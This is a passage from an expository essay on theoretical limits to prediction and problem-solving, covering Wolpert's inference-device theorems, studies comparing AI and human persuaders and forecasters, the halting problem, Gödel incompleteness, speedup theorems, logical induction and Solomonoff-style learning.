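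A device can meet this definition even if it is right by accident, or if its setup would more naturally go with some other question. The definition also does not restrict when the answer comes, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

Wolpert's first result is that every device fails to infer some variable. To prove this, let the variable Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Γ, the device must correctly answer whether Y is −1, the value that stands for "no". It would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no, which no setup can achieve.

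A device can fail to predict a variable that doesn't look like a question about the device. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, imagines that we ask Laplace a question in the morning and he settles on an answer before noon. In some states of the universe he is thinking "yes" at that moment, and the laws of physics determine which state each of these becomes by noon. We ask him whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states. If he thinks "yes", it will be inside, and if he thinks "no", it will be outside, so he is wrong either way. A faster computer wouldn't help him, and neither would writing the correct answer into its program. He could build a second predictor for the questions he gets wrong, but the two of them together form a device that gets another variable wrong.

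The second result concerns two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. He assumes they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. Suppose each could infer the other's conclusion.

1. Bob has a setup that correctly answers "is Alice's answer yes?". With this setup, his answer is always the same as hers.
2. Alice has a setup that correctly answers "is Bob's answer no?". With this setup, her answer is always the opposite of his.
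3. Since Bob and Alice are distinguishable, there is a history in which both setups occur.
4. In that history, their answers would be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

Two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other, though one may infer the other. Two trading programs that each try to predict the other's next order are in much the same position. In a set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

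The proofs hold with or without chaos, quantum mechanics, a finite speed of light or limits on computing power. They assume that the device is part of the histories it makes claims about, that it answers yes or no, that it can answer both a question and its negation, and that it must be right in every history with the relevant setup. Neither result would apply to an intelligence outside the universe whose answers were not physical events in it.

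The first result is a fairly weak limit, even for an intelligence inside the universe, because the variable it uses is constructed for one particular device. It resembles the truth in Fitch's paradox that only one agent is unable to learn. Wolpert shows that if U is countable, then for any variable with three or more values, some device infers it. A device could also fail to predict its own answers and still predict every election and storm correctly. Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong on one precise reading of his claim.

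The second result depends heavily on requiring certainty. Wolpert gives each history a probability and scores a device's answers to each question, where 1 means always right, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means always wrong. The device's overall score is the average across questions, using its best setup for each. Two distinguishable devices can then infer each other with scores arbitrarily close to 1. In his example, the two troublesome setups can still occur together but almost never do. Scores are limited, however, if the devices' setups are statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, the product of their scores can't exceed 1/4. For instance, both can score 1/2 if each always answers one question about the other correctly and does no better than chance on the opposite question.

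Probabilities don't rescue a device from the first result. Asked whether its own answer is no, it is wrong every time.

### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that human performance is close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

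The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

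| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which AI did slightly better than its average across all three experiments. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the estimate for AI.

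AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed mattered in only a few real tasks, but persuading strangers by text appears to be one of them.

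In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This still doesn't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because people often give to charity of their own accord. They had already set aside an earlier experiment, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, for the same reason. The critical reply *AI is not normal technology* counts their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be, but it is too early to say that about persuasion against self-interest. Their broader belief that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion does look wrong, at least for text conversations between strangers.

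Lasting persuasion may have a lower ceiling. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

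People and AI are more closely matched in forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots answer the same questions about world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of about as many that autumn. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The company's bot beat every human entrant in a separate Metaculus tournament on finance.

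A single Cup has so few questions that its results depend a good deal on luck. Only two of the ten best people in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th. Astral Codex Ten judges the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion from a different test. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, one AI system now ranks above the median forecast of superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. This is closer to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since a median combines the judgement of several people. It shows that AI can match trained forecasters and perhaps slightly outperform them, which is consistent with Narayanan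 and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform them.

Even a clear win for AI wouldn't tell us how much more improvement is possible. If the best human persuaders shift opinions by 9.7 points and AI shifts them by about 14, the best possible persuader can shift them by at least 14, but the limit might be 15 or 40. When a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match, in 1997, it became clear that people had not reached the limit of chess skill, but not how much stronger chess programs would become. A draw between AI and the best people wouldn't tell us where the limit is either. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI forecasters reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, there may be something special about that level. But they might also stop because they rely on the same news reports as people, or because further training of the same kind no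 longer helps.

Forecasting scores also don't show how much room forecasters have to improve. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best AI model scored 0.101. If every event in the test had a 9 per cent chance of happening, and no further information could improve that estimate, a forecaster who knew this would say 9 per cent each time and score about 0.082 on average. The superforecasters would then have no room to improve. If better information could have settled every question in advance, the best possible score would be 0, and they would have plenty of room. We can't tell from the scores which case is closer to the truth. Lorenz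 could estimate a limit for weather prediction because he had equations for how errors spread through moving air, but nobody has equations like that for an election.

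## Whether any solver could solve every problem

An agent that is very bad at predicting elections might still solve every problem that requires only thought and no data about the world, such as determining whether a large number is prime or whether a program will ever stop.

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) points out that any single yes-or-no question has a program that answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which program that is. For example, Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If one program prints "true" and another prints "false", one of them is right about the conjecture. The same goes for any finite list of yes-or-no questions. Ten questions have 1,024 possible lists of answers, and some program prints the right one.

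Limits appear only with infinite families of questions, such as "is n prime?" for every whole number n. Logicians call such a family a decision problem. A program solves it if, for every question in the family, it eventually stops and gives the right answer. If no program does this, the problem is undecidable. By Cantor's argument, there are far more infinite lists of answers than programs, so most families are undecidable. But most of these have no finite description, so nobody could pose them, which makes them less troubling than an undecidable family that fits into one sentence would be.

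### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing found a problem that no program can solve. The halting problem is to determine, for any program p and any input x, whether p eventually stops when it runs on x. All programs are numbered, and each takes a whole number as its input. Turing's result has a short proof.

1. Suppose that a program S solves the halting problem.
2. We can then write a program H that takes a number x and uses S to find out whether program x halts on input x. If S answers yes, H goes into an endless loop. If S answers no, H stops.
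3. H is itself on the list of programs, with some number h. Let H run on the input h.
4. If H halts on h, then S answers yes, so H loops for ever. If H does not halt on h, then S answers no, so H stops.
5. Both cases are contradictory, so S does not exist.

In a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, H does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal.

The halting problem is hard because of programs that never halt. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but a program that has run for a trillion steps might still stop at the next one.

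A more cautious solver never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. If we build H from this solver, any answer it gave about H on h would be wrong, so it must run forever without answering, and H runs forever too. Anyone who knows that the solver makes no mistakes can work this out and add the missing answer to it. The improved solver still makes no mistakes and covers one more case, but we can build a new H from it that it can't answer. So there is no best program among those that never make a mistake. The complete list of correct answers is a ceiling that none of them reaches, although each answer on the list is given by at least one of them.

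### Oracles and harder halting problems

Turing later imagined an oracle, a device that correctly answers every question in some undecidable family, which no ordinary program can do. A solver with an oracle for the halting problem could settle Goldbach's conjecture with a single question. It would write a program that checks the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would then ask the oracle whether this program halts.

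Other questions are harder to put to the oracle, such as whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, like 11 and 13. For any number n, the oracle can tell the solver whether a search for a pair beyond n would ever succeed. The solver could run a program that checks this with the oracle for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first "no". But if there are infinitely many pairs, the program never stops. The solver can't ask the oracle in advance whether it will stop, because the oracle answers only questions about programs that don't consult it.

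A second oracle could answer these new questions, but no program that uses only the first oracle can answer them all. The proof is the same as before, except that S and H may now consult the oracle. Programs that use the second oracle have a still harder halting problem, and so on. We could combine all these oracles into one device, which takes a number n and a question for the nth oracle. But this device can't solve the halting problem for programs that use it, so the series continues even after infinitely many oracles. The same proof works for any oracle, so no oracle can solve every problem.

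Two problems have the same Turing degree if an oracle for either one would let a program solve the other. One problem has a higher degree than another if an oracle for the first would let a program solve the second, but not the other way round. Some degrees cannot be ranked against each other. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently found pairs of undecidable problems that can both be solved with an oracle for halting, but neither of which can be solved with an oracle for the other. So even solvers with oracles can be only partially ranked, like the chess player and the navigator.

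Unlimited problem-solving is impossible for any agent, even one with no computational limits, if questions may refer to the agent's own answers. Suppose that the agent's answers to all questions are fixed. Then any program that consults the agent would either halt or not. One such program could ask the agent whether the program itself will halt, then do the opposite of what the agent answers. The agent must therefore get some of these questions wrong or leave them unanswered. This holds even if nobody ever consults the agent, because what a program would do with a given set of answers is a mathematical fact. One could reply that questions about the agent's own answers are illegitimate, as some philosophers say about Liar sentences.

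### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A mathematician who wants to know whether a program halts does not have to watch it run, since a proof may settle the question. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it applies to any formal system that meets these conditions:

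- A program can check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules.
- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- The system includes a little arithmetic. Seven simple axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough.

Any such system is incomplete, which means that its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute.

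Poonen derives a slightly weaker version from the halting problem. Suppose a system proves only true statements about halting and settles every case. A program could then list the system's theorems until it found either "p halts on x" or "p does not halt on x", and so solve the halting problem. The system must therefore leave some cases unsettled. There must be infinitely many of these, because a program could store the answers to finitely many. In each unsettled case, p never halts on x, because if it did, a record of the run would be a proof.

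The arithmetic condition matters because theories that don't meet it can be complete. In the 1940s Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theories of Euclidean geometry and of the real numbers are complete, and that a program can decide every question in them. A theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is also complete. An agent could therefore reach a maximum in elementary geometry but not in arithmetic.

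For some agents, a program can list all the mathematics they could ever know. One example is a computer that derives theorems forever without outside help. Such an agent's knowledge is consistent, because only truths can be known. If the agent also knows the basic axioms of arithmetic and can in principle follow any proof, there are truths of arithmetic that it will never know. Another agent could know one of these truths, for instance by adding it as an axiom, but the larger system would also have unprovable truths. This remains so however many axioms we add, provided that a program can still list them. As with halting, no agent of this kind knows more arithmetic than every other.

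*First Incompleteness Theorem*, a set of course notes from MIT, applies the argument to everything that people can recognise as true by any means. If a program could list these truths, it seems that we could construct Gödel's unprovable sentence for the list and recognise it as true, even though it would be missing from the list. J. R. Lucas in 1961 and later Roger Penrose used arguments like this to conclude that human minds are not machines. The usual reply is that the sentence is true only if the list is consistent, and people can't always tell whether a long, complicated list is consistent. Paul Benacerraf suggested that he might be a machine but be unable to find out which one.

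This reply seems right, and it applies to artificial reasoners as well. Such a reasoner may know a great deal about its own program, but it can't also know that everything the program lists is true. Gödel himself concluded from his theorem only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are equations about whole numbers that the human mind can never solve. He preferred the first option because he thought reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But even a mind that surpassed every machine would face the harder halting questions about programs that consult it.

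### Problems with no fastest program

A problem that a program can solve may still have no fastest solver. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for some computable problems, every program that solves the problem is much slower than another program that also solves it. We can choose in advance how large the improvement should be. For example, there is a problem for which, given any program that solves it, another program takes at most t steps where the first takes 2^t, on all but finitely many inputs. If one program takes 2^1,000 steps on some very large input, a second might take 1,000, and a third about 10. Although there is always a faster program overall, the improvements on any one input eventually run out, because each new program has its own exceptions, and these reach further and further along the list of inputs.

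Blum constructed the problem by a diagonal argument. The correct answer for each input is chosen to differ from the output of some program, on a list of all programs, that runs too fast on that input. One wrong answer is enough to rule a program out. The time limit for counting as too fast is enormous for the first programs on the list and much lower for later ones, so a solver spends most of its time simulating the early programs. It can skip the first hundred if it stores a table of the inputs used to rule them out. A table for the first thousand saves far more time. Each table is finite, so a program containing the right one exists, but no general method finds the right table for every number of skipped programs.

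Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that comes close to a ceiling on speed by considering only programs that are provably correct. It starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and does three things at once:

- It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same output as the original and keeps within a certain time limit, which may depend on the input.
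- It spends another tenth calculating these time limits for the input it has to deal with.
- It spends the remaining eight tenths running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

Let p be any program that the proof system can show to be correct, with a provable time limit t(x) on input x. The algorithm's total time is then at most

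5 t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. Since time limits are often quick to calculate, the first term dominates on large inputs.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes some multiple of n^2.81 steps. If there is a provably correct method that takes a multiple of n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even if no one ever discovers the method.

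The drawback is the size of the constant c. The algorithm may have to go through every shorter proof before it finds the right one, so each extra bit in the proof roughly doubles c. For a 1,000-bit proof, about two lines of text, c is greater than 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits, and no computer could run for that many steps. Hutter suggests that better ways to find proofs could reduce the constants, and notes that an older search algorithm has solved some difficult learning problems despite a similarly huge factor.

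Blum's theorem still applies to Hutter's algorithm. On Blum's problem, some program is exponentially faster than Hutter's on nearly all inputs. The proof system can't prove that this program is correct, because if it could, Hutter's algorithm would have found the program and stayed within a constant factor of its speed. The system can't prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct either, because such a proof would also prove the system's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't do that.

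The "all" in Hutter's title also covers fewer problems than it suggests. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), he counts a problem as well-defined if its solutions can be formally proved to be correct and to run within quickly computable time limits. This excludes the halting problem, because there is no correct program for the algorithm to find.

### Logical omniscience in the limit

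An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This doesn't require knowing every mathematical truth, since some truths don't follow from the agent's axioms. But a computable agent that knows basic arithmetic still can't be logically omniscient, because no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms.

Standard probability theory nevertheless requires it. If A implies B, a perfectly rational agent must be at least as confident in B as in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The agent must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated any digits. Giving the claim a probability of 10 per cent seems sensible, but it is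 irrational under the theory.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this requirement with one that a program can meet. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. A slow process of deduction proves more theorems each day. Traders buy and sell at the current prices, using strategies that a program can compute reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not.

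For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share every day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and from then on it makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. If a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1. A set of prices that changes over time is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can exploit it.

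The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. Its program simulates more and more traders and searches for prices at which they can't make much money. A sentence like "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" could have no such price, because a trader could buy it whenever its price was below 50 cents, sell it otherwise, and profit either way. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

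In the limit, a logical inductor gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, and its probabilities are consistent with each other. It often learns a pattern long before it could check the individual cases. If no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

A computable agent can approach logical omniscience but never reach it. At any finite time, a logical inductor still has wrong probabilities for some theorems. No program can calculate in general how long to wait before a given probability is close to its final value, because such a program would make it possible to decide which sentences are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and their guarantees about how fast it converges are poor.

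A logical inductor assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit, to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. Prices in such a market would estimate whether each sentence is provable, so the price of an unprovable truth would end up at zero. The logical inductor's lasting uncertainty is more reasonable, but it does not learn whether the sentence is true.

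### Whether unsolvable problems are artificial

The program H is constructed only to make a solver fail, and nobody needs to know whether it halts on its own number. Someone could therefore accept all these theorems and still think that every problem anyone cares about is solvable.

But undecidability is common in questions about software. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) describes Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, under which a property is undecidable if some programs have it, others lack it, and it depends on what a program computes rather than on how it was written. For example, if we could always tell whether a program will ever print "hello", we could also tell whether any program that prints nothing halts, which is undecidable. We would add an instruction to print "hello" at the end and check whether the new program ever prints it. Similarly, no program can always tell whether two programs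 do the same job, or whether a program will ever send a password to a stranger.

Mathematicians had also posed some undecidable problems before anyone knew they were undecidable. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether an equation such as x² + y² = 3 has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative. This one has none, while x² + y² = 2 has four. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such method exists. The proof turns each program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts.

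Poonen gives many more examples. In one, from 1961, Hao Wang asked whether copies of a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite floor so that touching edges match. Wang conjectured that any set that can cover the floor can do so in a repeating pattern. If that were true, one could alternate between searching for a repeating pattern and searching for a finite square that the tiles can't cover, and one of the searches would succeed. Robert Berger proved that the tiling problem is undecidable, so some sets of tiles must cover the floor only without repeating.

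Small changes to a problem can change whether it is decidable. A program can decide whether two knots in ordinary space are equivalent, but no program can even decide whether a sphere of three or more dimensions is unknotted. A program can decide whether a polynomial with rational coefficients is ever negative on the real numbers, but this becomes undecidable if the formula may also contain sines. Poonen notes that automatic homework graders face a version of this problem when they must decide whether two formulas define the same function.

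The objection is more convincing if it concerns individual questions. A grader may be able to handle every formula a student ever writes, and programmers can prove that many useful programs halt. Some natural theorems, such as Goodstein's theorem that certain sequences of numbers always end at zero, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but mathematicians have proved them from stronger axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with Cantor's continuum hypothesis, that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the usual axioms of set theory, and nobody knows whether it is true, false or neither. If it is neither, a perfect solver would not have to solve it.

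Undecidability therefore does not rule out a solver that could answer every question people will ever ask. If people ask finitely many questions, and each has a right answer, some program contains all the answers in a table. But one would have to answer the questions first to tell that program from those with wrong tables.

Even a decidable problem can take too many steps to solve in practice. The theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any program that decides it must take at least 2^(2^(kn)) steps for some statements of length n, where k is a positive constant. If k were 1/10, a statement 100 symbols long could take 2^1,024 steps, which is more than the cube of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A more intelligent agent might well find shortcuts for many of these statements, but it could not find one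 that works for all of them.

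## Whether there is a best possible learner

A learner starts without the right answers and works them out from what it observes, unlike a program that already contains a table of them. In the simplest formal version, the learner observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and guesses each bit before it appears. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on every guess is right. The learner may not detect when it has reached that point.

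In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a task in which the learner, after each bit, guesses a program that generates the whole sequence. The learner identifies the sequence in the limit if it eventually settles on one correct program. This is no harder than prediction, although it sounds harder. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, points out that a predictor that has made its last mistake has in effect guessed the entire sequence. We could then feed each of its predictions back to it as the next observation. If the predictor is computable, this procedure is a program that generates the sequence, and a learner could name it.

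One predictor has a wider range than another if it learns every sequence that the other learns and at least one more. A best predictor would learn every sequence that any predictor learns.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor is best. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the prediction. Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal method for drawing conclusions from evidence.

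For example, a predictor might guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and guess 0 if there is a tie. The first five steps would be as follows.

| Step | Bits seen so far | Prediction | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time. The sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and flip its answers. It is also very easy to learn, since a predictor that always guesses the opposite of the previous bit is right from the second bit onwards.

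The opposite sequence of a more sophisticated predictor may have no obvious pattern, but some computable predictor still learns it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, describes one that counts the bits seen so far, runs the program that generates the sequence, and reads off the next bit. This predictor might be useless for anything else, but Belot shows how to combine it with the original one. The combined predictor follows one of the two until it makes a mistake, then switches to the other until that one makes a mistake, and so on. If either of them learns the sequence, the switching eventually stops, because that predictor makes only finitely many mistakes. The combined predictor therefore learns every sequence that either of them learns. But it is also computable, so it has an opposite sequence of its own. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a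 cleverest learning machine".

Predicting with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the next bit can always be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Belot proves that there is still no best predictor even if predictors are allowed to keep making mistakes forever, as long as the mistakes become a smaller and smaller proportion of their guesses.

Some sets of sequences have a computable predictor that learns them all. Belot reports a theorem of Jānis Bārzdiņš that such a predictor exists exactly when a single computable time limit is long enough for programs to generate every sequence in the set, apart from finitely many bits of each. So for any computable time limit, some predictor learns all the sequences that fit within it, but there is always a longer computable limit that includes more sequences.

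There is no best predictor if we judge them on every infinite sequence of bits, even if we allow predictors that no program can carry out. After any finite string of bits, a predictor makes one guess about the rest of the sequence. There are only as many finite strings as whole numbers, and Cantor's argument shows that there are more infinite sequences than that, so each predictor fails to learn most sequences. We can always improve a predictor by changing it to also learn one of the sequences it misses.

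### Gold's theorem and the non-union theorem

Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every computable function. A sequence of bits is a function that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, so it is enough to show that no computable learner identifies every computable sequence of bits. Suppose one did. We could then construct a sequence in stages.

1. Take the bits produced so far, and consider two ways to continue: with zeros forever or with ones forever.
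2. Both of the resulting sequences are computable, and no program generates both. On at least one of them, the learner must therefore eventually name a different program from the one it names now.
3. Try both continuations, a bit at a time, until the learner changes its guess. Keep the bits that made it change.
4. Go back to step 1.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the learner changes its guess about this sequence infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies every computable sequence.

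A learner can identify more limited families. *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) lists Gold's results for languages, which are sets of strings. If an informant tells the learner which strings belong to the language and which do not, a computable learner can identify any primitive recursive language. Roughly, these are the languages that a program can recognise using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. The learner goes through a list of such programs and names the first one that fits the data. Every program on the list gives an answer for every string, so the learner can test each one against the data and eventually rule out any wrong one.

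Two computable predictors can always pool their successes by taking turns, but this doesn't always work for identification. In 1975 Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proved that there are families of functions such that one learner identifies the first, another identifies the second, and no computable learner identifies both. A standard example uses these families:

- Sequences with only finitely many ones. A learner can name the program that prints everything up to the last 1 seen so far, followed by zeros. It changes its guess only when another 1 appears.
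- Sequences that describe themselves. If such a sequence begins with exactly 57 ones, program number 57 generates the whole sequence. A learner can count the ones and name that program without ever changing its mind.

We can adapt Gold's construction to show that no single learner identifies both families. The sequence begins with a block of ones whose length is the number of the program that generates it. This is possible because, by a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number. At each stage, the two continuations are zeros forever, or a single 1 followed by zeros forever. Both belong to the first family, so a learner that identifies that family must change its guess on at least one of them. The finished sequence belongs to the second family, and the learner never settles on it.

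Prediction and identification differ because of the halting problem. A learner can tell that a prediction was wrong as soon as it sees the next bit, but a wrong program may stop printing without ever printing a wrong bit. A learner waiting for the program's next bit can't tell whether the program is slow or stuck, so it doesn't know when to switch to another one.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains several versions. The most straightforward one considers every computable hypothesis about how the sequence is generated. Each hypothesis assigns a probability, possibly 0 or 1, to each value the next bit could take. Its starting weight is 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. After each observation, the predictor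 multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observed bit. The predictor then forecasts the next bit using the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities.

Here is how this would work with only three hypotheses and some convenient starting weights.

| Bits seen | "All ones" | "1 and 0 in turn" | "Fair coin" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
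| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.06 |

After ten alternating bits, the correct hypothesis has 99.9 per cent of the remaining weight.

We can put a limit on the full predictor's errors. Suppose the true source has complexity K. Its weight in the average starts at 2^(−K), so the predictor gives any string of bits at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. If we score predictions by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability they gave to what happened, the predictor's total loss is at most K greater than that of someone who knew the source from the beginning. A standard inequality, named after Mark Pinsker, converts this into a bound on squared error:

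expected total of (p − q)² ≤ ½ K ln 2,

where p is the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, q is the true probability, and we add up the squared differences over the whole infinite sequence. If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01, so we can expect no more than about 34,700 errors of that size. If the source is deterministic, the predictor gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times.

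If only computable sequences count, this predictor therefore has the widest possible range, as does any other predictor that learns them all. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory of intelligence, uses a version of this predictor to plan its actions.

The predictor can't be computable, however, by Putnam's argument. To average the hypotheses, a program would have to separate those that always give a probability from those that stall, and no program can do that. Around 1970 Leonid Levin worked out a version that includes hypotheses that stall. A program can then estimate the total weight of any string, and its estimates only rise towards the true value. But each prediction is the ratio of two such weights, and while the estimates of both are still rising, the ratio can go up or down.

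Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can estimate Levin's predictions in this steadily rising way. If one could, we could print ones until its estimate for another 1 rose above one half, then print a 0, and repeat. This sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many zeros, but the predictor would predict a 1 before each of them. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't permanently solve the problem, because Putnam's argument would then apply to the sequences that programs can generate with the oracle. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens with each more powerful oracle.

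Some researchers still treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that practical systems should approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal gives them much guidance. Any computable approximation fails to learn some computable sequence, so it loses the property that made the ideal attractive. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of language and limit on running time. This objection seems right about practical advice, but it doesn't affect the theorem that a predictor without computational limits can learn every computable sequence.

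### The complexity of powerful predictors

For any number n, some computable predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of at most n bits. Legg constructs one by giving it a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits print forever. To predict bit number 500, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed 500 bits. It then takes the first of these, in alphabetical order, whose output matches the bits observed so far, and predicts that program's 500th bit. At first, some of the h programs may be ones that later stop printing, but there are only finitely many of those, so they eventually drop out. Writing down h takes little more than n bits, so the predictor's complexity is only slightly greater than n.

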